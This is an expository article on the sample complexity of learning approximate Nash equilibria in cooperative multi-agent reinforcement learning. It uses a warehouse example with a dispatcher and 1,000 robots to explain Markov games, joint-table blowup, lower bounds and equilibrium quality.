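# Learning approximate Nash equilibria in cooperative Markov games with many agents: how many samples it takes

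## The setting: a team learning in a shared environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a decision maker, called an agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn more reward over time. Multi-agent reinforcement learning studies several agents that act at once in the same environment, where what happens to each depends on what the others do. Agents that all receive the same reward form a team, and the usual mathematical model of a learning team is the cooperative Markov game. Robot fleets, power grids and online marketplaces all fit this model to some degree.

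The main obstacle is the amount of data needed. The number of situations a team can face grows exponentially with its size, so a learner cannot experience all of them when the team is large. Much of the theory is therefore about finding an approximate Nash equilibrium, which is a weaker goal than finding the best possible team behaviour. An approximate Nash equilibrium is a set of behaviours, one per agent, from which no agent can gain more than a small amount by changing only its own. The number of observations needed to find one depends a good deal on the structure of the environment and on what each agent can see.

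*Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling* (Anand and Karmarkar, 2026) simulates a warehouse with a central dispatcher and 1,000 mobile robots spread over five zones. The dispatcher chooses which zone gets priority for charging stations, loading docks and clear pathways. Each robot chooses whether to stay in its zone or move up or down by one. The warehouse runs best when most of the robots are in the priority zone.

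### One decision maker

The zones are numbered 0 to 4. If the fleet is a single robot that never leaves zone 2, only the dispatcher has decisions to make. The dispatcher then faces a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of one agent in a changing environment. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$ for each state and action, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. Here the state is the zone that currently has priority, and the action is the zone the dispatcher wants priority to move to.

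The request usually takes effect. Anand and Karmarkar give every possible next zone a score of 0.1, plus 3 if it is the requested zone and 0.5 if it is the current one. A softmax (exponentiate each score, then divide by the total) turns the scores into probabilities. If the dispatcher requests a different zone, priority moves there at the next step with probability 0.81, stays put with probability 0.07, and moves to each of the other three zones with probability 0.04. If the dispatcher requests the current zone, priority stays there with probability 0.89.

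The reward has two parts. The dispatcher's part is 4 minus the distance between the current and requested zones, so larger shifts immediately reduce the reward. The robot's part is 10 if it stands in the priority zone. Otherwise it is $2/(1+d)$, where $d$ is its distance from that zone around the ring of five zones. This is 1 for a neighbouring zone and about 0.67 for one two steps away.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability distribution over actions. Its value is the expected sum of discounted rewards from a given starting state, and its Q-function is the same sum with the first action fixed in advance. In the notation of Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*:

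$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0=s\Big], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big].$$

In the warehouse, $\gamma = 0.95$, so a reward 20 steps away has a weight of 0.36 and one 100 steps away has a weight of 0.006. The weights over all steps add up to $1/(1-\gamma) = 20$. This sum is called the effective horizon, and it is roughly how many steps ahead the agent has to consider.

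Every MDP with finitely many states and actions has at least one policy that is best from all starting states at once. To find it, it is enough to know the optimal Q-function, because the agent can then simply take the action with the highest Q in each state. The classical way to compute that function is to start from any guess and apply the Bellman update over and over:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a').$$

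Suppose priority is now at zone 0, two steps from the parked robot, and the initial guess is zero everywhere. The first update counts only the immediate rewards, which are 4.67 for keeping priority at zone 0 and 2.67 for asking for zone 2. A dispatcher that stopped there would keep priority at zone 0. The second update also counts the value of the zone each request leads to. Zone 2 is now worth 14 and the other zones about 5, and a request for zone 2 moves priority there with probability 0.81. Asking for zone 2 is now better, at 14.33 against 9.36 for keeping zone 0. Each further update extends the horizon by one step and multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, reducing the error a hundredfold takes about 90 updates.

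All this assumes that the dispatcher knows $P$. A learner does not, so it replaces the sum over $s'$ with an average over next states it has observed, which raises the question of how many samples it needs. Anand and Karmarkar use 30 observed next states per update in their simulation.

### Several decision makers

If the robots also learn, the MDP no longer fits. The robots are part of the dispatcher's environment, so the transition probabilities shift as the robots change their behaviour while the dispatcher is learning. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, criticised the single-agent theory on these grounds and took the remedy from game theory.

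Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, had introduced the model four decades earlier. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call it the first general dynamic model of a game. Two opponents move simultaneously, one wins what the other loses, and their two moves together determine both the payoff and the probabilities of the next state. As Kalogiannis (2021) explains in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, every pair of moves also has some positive probability of ending the game, which keeps the total payoff finite. Littman likewise interprets the discount factor as the probability that play continues. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the warehouse would have a 5 per cent chance of closing after each step and would last 20 steps on average. Shapley proved that such games have a well-defined value using an operation that, like the Bellman update, shrinks errors by a constant factor each time.

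A Markov game (or stochastic game) has $n$ players. In each state, every player picks an action, and these choices form the joint action $a = (a_1,\dots,a_n)$. The current state and the joint action determine the probabilities of the next state, and each player $i$ has its own reward function $r_i(s,a)$. An MDP is the case $n=1$. Littman studied two opposed players and noted that this restriction leaves out cooperation. In a cooperative game, all the reward functions are identical, so the whole team has a single value function $V^\pi$, where $\pi$ is now the joint policy, the collection of all the players' policies. If each agent has its own state, such as a robot's zone, the joint state is the list of all the agents' states.

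Agents could remember the whole history of play and act on it, but the policies in most of this theory depend only on the current state, or on whatever part of it the agent can see.

A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if no player can raise its own value by switching to another policy while everyone else's stays fixed. Deng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, credit Shapley with the existence proof for two opposed players and Fink with the extension to many players and arbitrary rewards. The approximate version allows a slack $\varepsilon$. In a team game, $\pi$ is an $\varepsilon$-approximate Nash equilibrium if, for every state $s$, every player $i$ and every alternative policy $\tilde\pi_i$ open to that player,

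$$V^{\pi}(s) \;\ge\; V^{(\tilde\pi_i,\, \pi_{-i})}(s) - \varepsilon,$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ means the policies of everyone except $i$. The inequality compares $\pi$ with changes by one player at a time, and is silent on changes that several players make together.

The size of $\varepsilon$ has to be judged against the scale of the rewards. Chi and colleagues normalise rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so at $\gamma = 0.95$ no value exceeds 20. Rewards in the warehouse can reach 14.5 per step, so values can reach 290. An $\varepsilon$ of 3 would be 15 per cent of the range under the normalised rewards but about 1 per cent in the warehouse.

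### The warehouse in symbols

Anand and Karmarkar call the dispatcher the global agent and the robots local agents, hence the subscripts $g$ and $l$. The dispatcher plays the role of a coordinator: it influences everyone, while the robots are interchangeable. Write $s_g$ and $a_g$ for the dispatcher's state and action, and $s_i$ and $a_i$ for those of robot $i$. The common reward is

$$r(s,a) = r_g(s_g,a_g) + \frac{r_l(s_1,s_g,a_1) + \dots + r_l(s_n,s_g,a_n)}{n},$$

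and the next states follow

$$s_g' \sim P_g(\cdot \mid s_g, a_g), \qquad s_i' \sim P_l(\cdot \mid s_i, s_g, a_i) \quad \text{for each robot } i.$$

The symbol $\sim$ means "is a random draw from".

| Symbol | Meaning | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| $n$ | number of local agents | 1,000 robots |
| $k$ | number of robots whose zones the dispatcher sees at each step | 1 to 50 |
| $S_l$ | states of one local agent | 5 zones |
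| $A_l$ | actions of one local agent | 3: stay, up, down |
| $S_g$ | states of the coordinator | 5: the zone with priority |
| $A_g$ | actions of the coordinator | 5: the zone requested |
| $\gamma$ | discount factor | 0.95 |
| $\varepsilon$ | accuracy, in units of value | values reach at most 290 |
| $\delta$ | probability that learning fails | chosen in advance |

Vertical bars give the size of a set, so $|S_l| = 5$.

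The dispatcher's reward $r_g$ and transitions $P_g$ are the same as in the one-robot example. Suppose 600 robots are in zone 2, 400 are in zone 3, and all of them choose to stay. If priority is at zone 2 and the request is to keep it there, the team collects $4 + 0.6 \cdot 10 + 0.4 \cdot 1 = 10.4$ in that step. If priority is at zone 0 and the request is to leave it there, the team collects 4.67.

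Robots are slow to respond. Their next zone also comes from a softmax, in which a zone gets 3.5 points if the robot is already there, 1.5 if the robot is heading for it and 0.3 if it has priority, plus 0.1 in every case. A robot in zone 1 that tries to move up to zone 2 while zone 2 has priority succeeds in a given step with probability 0.14 and stays put with probability 0.79. The dispatcher can move the priority much faster than the robots can change zones, so its main job is to work out where the robots are concentrated. The robot's reward also includes a small bonus for its action. Anand and Karmarkar describe moving as penalized, but their listed bonuses are 0, +0.5 and −0.3, which, taken in the order stay, up, down, would reward a robot for moving up. This oddity of the benchmark doesn't affect the general theory.

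In this special structure, robots never collide or queue, and one robot's move does not directly affect another's next zone or reward. The robots are linked only through the dispatcher's state, which they influence only through the actions the dispatcher chooses after seeing some of them. The dispatcher sees $s_g$ and the zones of $k$ robots, and its policy has the form $\pi_g(s_g, s_1, \dots, s_k)$. Each robot sees its own zone and the current priority, and all robots share one policy $\pi_l(s_i, s_g)$.

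The warehouse's transition model is therefore small. However many robots there are, $P_g$ consists of 25 probability distributions over the five zones, one for each dispatcher state and action, and $P_l$ consists of 75. The table of values does grow with the fleet, because a value function defined on joint states needs an entry for each one, and this warehouse has $5^{1001}$ joint states.

### What counts as a sample

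*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines the sample complexity of a learning problem as the smallest number of samples that guarantees an error below a chosen threshold $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a single agent, the error is usually the gap between the learned policy's value and the best possible value. For an equilibrium, it is the most any player could gain by deviating.

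Reducing the error $\varepsilon$ takes many more samples than reducing the failure probability $\delta$. In the simplest case, we estimate a single transition probability by the frequency with which the transition occurs in $N$ independent trials. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, shows that $N = \ln(2/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ trials are enough. By this formula, an error of at most 0.01 with a failure probability of 5 per cent takes about 18,400 trials. Halving the error quadruples that to nearly 74,000, whereas cutting the failure probability tenfold raises it only to about 30,000. Bounds for learning whole policies mostly scale the same way, with $1/\varepsilon^2$ and the logarithm of $1/\delta$, and methods compete to reduce the other factors in the bound.

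The number of samples needed also depends on how the learner gets them. The most favorable setting is a generative model, a simulator that accepts any state and action and returns a random next state, so the learner can sample rare situations as often as common ones. The most natural method draws $N$ next states for every state-action pair, estimates the transition probabilities from their frequencies, and solves the estimated MDP as if it were the real one. Chi and colleagues justify this setting partly because such simulators exist in some applications, and partly because it lets them study the statistical limits of learning without the complication of exploration.

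In live interaction, the next state follows from the last action. A dispatcher that wants to learn what happens when the whole fleet is in zone 4 has to wait until the fleet is there, and it may give up reward to bring this about. *Offline* learning removes even that option because it works from a fixed log of historical data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) stresses that the guarantees of offline learning depend on the quality of the log as well as its length. Suppose a previous dispatcher always requested the zone that already had priority. The log then covers 5 of the 25 combinations of dispatcher state and action, and a learner could not find out what a change of priority does even from a million more such entries.

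For these reasons, a bound of, say, a million samples from a simulator can't be compared directly with a bound of two million from live operation. Even the unit can differ. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts a single transition as one sample from a generative model, but a whole episode of $H$ steps as one sample of live interaction. With episodes of 100 steps, the length of Anand and Karmarkar's evaluation runs, the two units differ by a factor of 100, whatever the algorithm. The count is also ambiguous for teams, since one step of the warehouse yields 1,000 robot transitions, which an author may count as one sample or as 1,000.

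A learner with a generative model can imitate live interaction by feeding each returned state back in as the next query, so it can achieve whatever live learning can with the same number of transitions. Live learning can't always match a simulator, so a guarantee proved for a simulator may not hold for a fleet that is learning on the job. Anand and Karmarkar prove their main guarantees for a learner with a simulator, which draws next states from $P_g$ and $P_l$ on request. They also give a version of the dispatcher's learning step that works from historical data, with a similar guarantee.

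## Why learning one central policy becomes intractable as the team grows

A team with a single shared reward has no conflicts of interest, so it can be treated as one agent. A central learner observes the joint state, chooses the joint action and applies the Bellman update, so single-agent theory covers this case unchanged. But the Q-table needs one entry for every combination of joint state and joint action, so it becomes too large as the team grows.

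### Counting the joint table

For the warehouse with its 1,000 robots, the joint Q-table has

$$|S_g|\,|A_g|\,\big(|S_l|\,|A_l|\big)^n = 25 \cdot 15^{1000} \approx 3 \times 10^{1177}$$

entries, and each extra robot multiplies that number by 15. Anand, Karmarkar and Qu (2024), in *Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study the same kind of system and point out that one round of Bellman updates costs time in proportion to the size of this table.

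The number of joint state-action pairs is a product of two exponentials. There are $5^{1001}$ joint states, or about $5 \times 10^{699}$, and $5 \cdot 3^{1000}$ joint actions, or about $7 \times 10^{477}$. Either exponential can occur without the other. If the robots followed a fixed rule and only the dispatcher made decisions, there would be just 5 actions to compare in each of the $5^{1001}$ states. If 1,000 drivers each picked one of three routes once, under fixed conditions, there would be a single state and $3^{1000}$ joint actions. The distinction matters because some methods remove only one exponential.

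### How many samples one very large agent needs

For a single agent with a simulator, theorists now know the necessary number of samples up to a constant factor. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, found the right dependence on the horizon for estimating the optimal Q-function. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, settled the matter for learning a policy. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1, a number of samples of the order of

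$$\frac{S A}{(1-\gamma)^3 \varepsilon^2}\, \log\frac{S A}{\delta}$$

is enough to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best value in every state, and some MDPs of that size require this many. The natural method of solving an estimated MDP achieves it.

The factor $SA$ is there because, with no further assumptions, draws for one state-action pair carry no information about any other. The horizon factor is $1/(1-\gamma)^3$, which is 8,000 at $\gamma = 0.95$. At this discount, the value of the next state can lie anywhere between 0 and 20, so an average over $N$ draws is off by about $20/\sqrt{N}$. Adding that error over roughly 20 steps gives $400/\sqrt{N}$, and getting this below $\varepsilon$ would take $N = 160{,}000/\varepsilon^2$ draws per pair. A tighter bound follows from the total reward, which never exceeds 20 and so has a variance of at most 400. The variances of the individual steps therefore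 sum to at most 400, and over 20 steps the standard deviations add up to at most $\sqrt{20 \cdot 400} \approx 89$ instead of 400. This lowers the requirement to $N = 8{,}000/\varepsilon^2$.

The table below applies the formula to small warehouses, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, which is 1 per cent of the highest possible value. The figures leave out the logarithm and the constant factor.

| Robots | Joint states | Joint actions | Q-table entries | Samples | Time at a billion samples per second |
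|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 125 | 45 | 5,625 | $1.1 \times 10^{9}$ | 1 second |
| 10 | $4.9 \times 10^{7}$ | $3.0 \times 10^{5}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{13}$ | $2.9 \times 10^{18}$ | 91 years |
| 20 | $4.8 \times 10^{14}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{10}$ | $8.3 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{30}$ | 53 trillion years |

Zurek and Chen's upper bound carries a constant factor of $37^2 = 1{,}369$, while their lower bound, converted to the same accuracy, carries one of about 1/70,000. For two robots, the bounds therefore only place the number of samples needed between about $10^5$ and $10^{13}$. But going from 2 robots to 20 multiplies both ends of that range by more than $10^{21}$. Even the lower bound for 20 robots is above $10^{27}$ samples, which would take more than 40 billion years to collect at the rate in the table. The logarithm matters little by comparison, since it grows only in proportion to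 the number of robots.

The lower bound applies to learners that decide in advance how often to query each pair. A learner that adapts its queries as it goes gains little, because an older lower bound that Zurek and Chen list covers adaptive learners and is still proportional to $SA$. A more serious limitation is that both bounds are worst-case results, which means that *some* process with this many states and actions is that hard to learn, but the warehouse may well not be.

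### A game with one secret combination

For team games in general, no algorithm can avoid needing a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of agents, as the number of joint actions does. A short proof uses a game in which $n$ agents each set a switch to 0 or 1, once. The team earns 1 if the switches match a secret combination $a^*$ and 0 otherwise. The game has no state, no randomness and no later steps to plan for.

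Suppose someone draws $a^*$ uniformly from the $2^n$ possible combinations. Until the learner hits it, every trial returns 0, so the learner gets no information beyond the fact that the combinations it has tried are wrong. Any algorithm (with its own coin flips fixed in advance) therefore has a predetermined list of combinations that it will try for as long as the answer is 0. The first $q$ items on the list cover at most $q$ of the $2^n$ possibilities, so

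$$\Pr[\text{the learner has found } a^* \text{ after } q \text{ trials}] \;\le\; \frac{q}{2^n}.$$

The learner may also guess at the end without having found the secret combination. A policy that randomises over joint actions has a value equal to the probability it gives to $a^*$. To be within 0.4 of the optimum, it must give $a^*$ a probability of at least 0.6, which it can do for only one combination. The final guess therefore counts as one more trial, and the chance of success after $q$ trials is at most $(q+1)/2^n$. A learner that succeeds 95 per cent of the time for every possible combination also does so when the combination is random, so it needs at least $0.95 \cdot 2^n - 1$ trials. That is almost a million for 20 agents and about $10^{301}$ for 1,000.

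The bound stays the same even if the agents pool everything they see and one computer chooses for all of them. Knowing the reward function in advance, as Zurek and Chen assume, doesn't help either, because the transitions can hide the right combination of actions. That combination leads to a state with reward 1, and every other combination leads to a state with reward 0. If the rewards were noisy, so that the right combination only raised the chance of a reward by $\varepsilon$, each combination would need about $1/\varepsilon^2$ trials and the total would be about $2^n/\varepsilon^2$. This has the same form as the general bound, with $2^n$ in place of $A$. The game shows that the team optimum takes many samples to learn, but it doesn't show this for an equilibrium, since nearly every combination in the game is already one.

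The joint states lead to a similar lower bound, even with a single decision maker who has only two actions. Suppose that instead of switches there are $n$ lamps, each on or off at random, and one operator with two buttons. For each of the $2^n$ lamp patterns, one button gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, with no relation between patterns. Each query reveals the right button for only one pattern. A learner that leaves ten patterns unqueried has a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing all ten correctly, which it must do to be near-optimal in every state.

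Both examples are hard because the team gets no partial credit. If the team in the switch game earned the *fraction* of switches in the right position, $n+1$ trials would be enough. The team would set all the switches to 0, then flip each one in turn and see whether the reward rises or falls. With 20 agents, that takes 21 trials instead of almost a million.

### Samples and computation are separate obstacles

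The switch game is hard only because finding the combination takes many samples. Once the combination is known, there is nothing left to compute. In other games, a learner may know every transition probability exactly, and so need no samples, but still be unable to work out what to do.

The problem stays tractable while the whole table fits in memory. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis start from the known fact that an MDP given as an explicit list of states, actions and probabilities can be solved in polynomial time. In *Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexities for Solving Discounted Markov Decision Process* (2018), Sidford, Wang and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time obeys the same near-optimal bound as its sample count. But the running time is polynomial in the number of states, and the warehouse has $5^{1001}$ states even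 though its description fits on a page. Anand and colleagues place cooperative multi-agent learning close to a class of problems known in complexity theory as "succinctly described" MDPs. For these, the natural question is whether an algorithm can use the short description without building the table.

Some control problems with short descriptions but exponentially many states provably cannot be solved in polynomial time. In *The Complexity of Optimal Queueing Network Control*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1994) studied a network of servers and queues with several classes of customers. Whenever a server finishes with a customer, the controller can choose where that customer goes next and whom the server takes next, aiming to maximise a weighted throughput. The description consists of service times and routing probabilities. The state records how many customers of each class are present and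 which class each server is serving, so the number of states is exponential in the size of the description. They proved that finding the best policy is EXP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. This rules out a polynomial-time algorithm even if P = NP.

The proof builds a queueing network that simulates a computer with a small memory. The positions of certain customers among the servers encode the contents of the memory, and one extra customer makes a round trip for every step of the computation. If the controller makes an illegal step, the extra customer is delayed and throughput drops. If the computation ends in rejection, the round trip takes very slightly longer. An algorithm that quickly found the best achievable throughput could therefore also quickly determine the outcome of any such computation.

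A problem with a short description is not always hard. In the multi-armed bandit problem, a decision maker faces $N$ separate processes and advances one of them at each step while the others stand still. The number of joint states is exponential in $N$, but an optimal policy can compute an index for each process from that process's state alone and always advance the process with the highest index. In the *restless* bandit, the other processes keep moving too. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that this problem is PSPACE-complete even without any randomness, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Most researchers believe that such problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has proved it.

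The restless bandit closely resembles the warehouse problem. In both, many processes change state and generate rewards separately, but one decision maker's choice affects them all. A fleet of 1,000 different robots would probably be difficult to control for many of the same reasons. Identical robots may be easier to control, because only the number of robots in each zone matters.

A learner that knows how the warehouse model is structured, however, needs relatively few samples. The model's 100 transition distributions contain 500 probabilities. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 50,000 draws from each distribution, or 5 million in all, put every estimate within 0.01 of the truth with 95 per cent confidence. Reliable predictions about a larger fleet require smaller errors per robot, but this raises the number of draws at most in proportion to $n^2$. The obstacle for this learner is planning,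 because even with an excellent model it cannot run the Bellman update on $5^{1001}$ states. Sample counts in this literature can combine the difficulty of learning the model with that of planning. In Anand and Karmarkar, for example, the learner draws fresh samples for every entry of its table, so the sample count also depends on the number of entries.

### When the problem splits into small ones

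Suppose the priority zone in the warehouse never changes, and drop the dispatcher. Each robot's next zone now depends only on its own zone and action, and the team's reward is the average of the robots' individual rewards. The joint table still has $15^{1000}$ entries, but nobody needs it, because

$$Q^*(s,a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i^*(s_i, a_i),$$

where $Q_i^*$ is the optimal Q-function of robot $i$ on its own. To see why, run the Bellman update from an initial guess of zero. Zero is trivially an average of separate terms. If the current guess is such an average, the best joint action is just each robot's own best action, since no term involves two robots. The expected value of the next state splits up in the same way, so the new guess is again an average of separate terms. The property survives every update and therefore holds in the limit.

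A thousand separate tables of 15 entries have 15,000 entries in total. At the accuracy used in the table above, each entry needs 200,000 samples, so the total is 3 billion, about three times what the joint table required for two robots. If the simulator moves the whole fleet at once, each step supplies a transition for every robot, and 3 million steps are enough. A central learner that filled in the joint table would use a number of samples exponential in the number of robots, which this problem doesn't require.

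Bringing back the dispatcher breaks the argument at one specific point. The rewards still add up, and the robots still move separately once the priority is given. But the dispatcher has to make one request for the whole fleet, so the update now takes a maximum over a sum:

$$V(s) = \max_{a_g} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{a_i}\, q_i(s_g, s_i, a_g, a_i).$$

The outer maximum does not split by robot as the inner one does, because a request that suits the robots in zone 2 may be wrong for those in zone 4. After one such step, the value is no longer a sum of separate terms, so the next update need not split over the robots' actions either.

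### Assuming structure or aiming lower

One response is to assume that the large process has some regularity that a learner can exploit. Wang, Yan and Fan (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Linearly-Parameterized MDPs with a Generative Model*, do this for a single agent. They assume that the transition probabilities of every state-action pair are a combination of $K$ features known in advance, with unknown weights shared by all pairs. Up to logarithms, the sample bound becomes

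$$\frac{K}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2},$$

with no trace of $S$ or $A$. The difficulty has moved into the assumption. Take the switch game in the version where the secret sits in the transitions. Features chosen before anyone knows the secret would have to be able to express all $2^n$ possible secrets, and these are linearly independent functions of the joint action, so $K$ would have to be at least $2^n$. Features help when somebody already knows something useful about the process.

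The other response is to give up on the team optimum. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) observe in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* that any algorithm that models the entire game needs a number of samples that grows with the number of joint actions, and that learners can avoid this by working only with their own actions and values. But if the players' rewards are arbitrary, finding a Nash equilibrium still takes a number of samples exponential in the number of players. Finding a coarse correlated equilibrium avoids this exponential growth. In such an equilibrium, the players may coordinate their random choices, and nobody gains by opting out in advance.

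Li, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model*, have a bound for this weaker goal. In a game of $H$ steps with $m$ players, where player $i$ has $A_i$ actions, their algorithm needs on the order of

$$\frac{H^4\, S\,(A_1 + \dots + A_m)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, again up to logarithms. The product of the action counts has become a sum. For the warehouse that means 3,005 in place of $7 \times 10^{477}$. The factor $S$ is still there, however, and in the warehouse it stands for $5^{1001}$ joint states.

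## What a Nash equilibrium guarantees in a team, and what it does not

Whether the weaker goal is good enough depends on how much value a team can lose by settling for an equilibrium, which ranges from none in some games to all of it in others.

### Four goals

Fix a starting state, so that every joint policy $\pi$ has a single number $V^\pi$ as its value. Each player $i$ has a policy class $\Pi_i$, the set of policies it is able to carry out. A team optimum is a joint policy $\pi^*$ with

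$$V^{\pi^*} \ge V^{\pi} \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi_1 \times \dots \times \Pi_n .$$

A Nash equilibrium in a team guarantees only that no player can raise the team's expected return by changing their policy alone. In an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium, such a change can raise it by at most $\varepsilon$.

A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution $\sigma$ over joint policies. Imagine a mediator who draws a joint policy from $\sigma$ and tells each player its part. A player may opt out, but it has to choose its replacement policy before the draw, while the others go on following the mediator. The distribution is an $\varepsilon$-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium if no player gains more than $\varepsilon$ by opting out:

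$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\sigma}\big[V^{\pi}\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\sigma}\big[V^{(\tilde\pi_i,\,\pi_{-i})}\big] - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and every } \tilde\pi_i \in \Pi_i .$$

Every team optimum is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who deviates within its class only produces another joint policy in $\Pi_1\times\dots\times\Pi_n$, and none of those is worth more than the optimum. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, trace this observation to Marschak and Radner's 1972 work on team theory. Every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, since $\sigma$ can put all its weight on one joint policy. The converses of both statements are false.

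### The climbing game

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) gives the standard example. Two agents each choose one of three actions, and both receive the payoff shown in the table.

| | B plays 1 | B plays 2 | B plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plays 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| A plays 2 | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| A plays 3 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The team optimum is for both agents to play action 1, which earns 11. Both playing action 2 earns only 7, but it is also an equilibrium, because the team would get −30 or 6 if A alone changed its action, and −30 or 0 if B alone did.

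Claus and Boutilier had two simple Q-learners play this game repeatedly, and they settled on the equilibrium with reward 7. Early on, each agent's partner acts almost at random, so actions 1, 2 and 3 earn on average about −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7 for A and −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7 for B. Both agents therefore start with the safe action 3, for a reward of 5. B then finds that action 2 earns 6 while A keeps playing 3, A finds that switching to action 2 as well earns 7, and they stay there. Claus and Boutilier show that their learners almost surely converge to some deterministic equilibrium if exploration fades at the right rate, but the theorem does not guarantee that it is the better one.

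To leave the worse equilibrium, both agents must change actions at the same time. If only one switches to action 1, the payoff falls from 7 to −30. Even if A suspects that B is about to switch from action 2 to action 1, action 1 is A's best reply only if the probability of that switch is above 77 per cent. Below that, A does better with action 2 or the safe action 3.

The game also has an equilibrium worse than 7. If each agent plays 1 with probability 5/16 and 3 with probability 11/16, the expected reward is 55/16, or about 3.4, and neither agent can do better by changing its strategy alone. Coarse correlated equilibria can be even worse. Suppose a mediator has both agents play 1 with probability 0.65, both play 2 with probability 0.13, and one play 1 while the other plays 2 with probability 0.11 each way. The team then loses 30 in 22% of the rounds, and the average reward is only 1.46.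 Still, neither agent gains by opting out, because it would have to commit to one action without knowing what the mediator will tell its partner, and the most it could get that way is 1.44.

A central planner would look up the largest number in the table. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that treating a common-payoff game as one decision process over joint actions is correct for such a planner but misleading for independent learners. The reduction keeps the optimal value but loses the information about which of several optimal joint actions each agent will pick. This can matter even when all the good outcomes are equally good. Emmons and colleagues describe two identical self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The team earns 2 if the taxis split up and 1 if both serve the same group. There are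 two optimal ways to split up, and the taxis have to settle on the same one. If each tosses a coin instead, the expected reward is 1.5. This is an equilibrium because either choice earns an expected 1.5 against a partner who tosses a coin.

### Equilibria worth nothing

In the switch game, the team gets a reward only for the secret combination. If a combination differs from the secret in at least two places, it is still wrong after any one agent flips its switch, so the reward stays 0. No agent can gain by acting alone, so every such combination is an exact Nash equilibrium with reward 0.

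Every combination is an equilibrium except the $n$ that differ from the secret in exactly one place. With 20 agents, that is 20 exceptions out of 1,048,576, so a learner that picks a combination at random, with no trials, finds an exact equilibrium with probability above 99.99 per cent. If every agent tosses a coin instead, the result is always an approximate equilibrium, because an agent that knew its correct setting could raise the team's chance of winning only from $2^{-20}$ to $2^{-19}$, a gain of less than one in a million. Weakening the goal removes the exponential sample requirement here, but only because almost every combination meets the weaker goal.

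In the version with partial credit, any agent with a wrong switch gains $1/n$ by flipping it, so the only exact equilibrium is the optimum. But with 1,000 agents and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, having every switch wrong is an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium, because no agent alone can gain more than 0.001. It is worth 0, while the optimum is worth 1. An $\varepsilon$ that is small relative to the value of the game can still be large relative to what one agent can change.

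### Bounds on the loss

Game theorists measure the loss by the price of anarchy, the value of the worst equilibrium divided by the optimal value. This ratio is 0 in the switch game, so no positive lower bound holds for all team games, and the known bounds assume some structure.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Markov Games with Decoupled Dynamics*, study games in which each agent's next state depends only on its own state and action, and each agent sees only its own state. For a team with common reward $v$, their condition (called smoothness) asks for two constants $\lambda > 0$ and $\mu \ge 0$ such that, for all states and actions $(s,a)$ and all alternatives $(s^*,a^*)$,

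$$\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[ v(s,a) - v\big((s_i^*, s_{-i}),(a_i^*,a_{-i})\big)\Big] \;\le\; (1+\mu)\,v(s,a) - \lambda\, v(s^*,a^*).$$

Each term on the left is what the team would lose if agent $i$ alone switched to its part of the alternative plan. If $(s,a)$ comes from an equilibrium and $(s^*,a^*)$ from the optimum, the left side summed over time is at least 0, because no agent can improve the team's value by switching alone. Therefore $0 \le (1+\mu)V^{\text{eq}} - \lambda V^{*}$, so every equilibrium achieves at least $\lambda/(1+\mu)$ of the optimal value.

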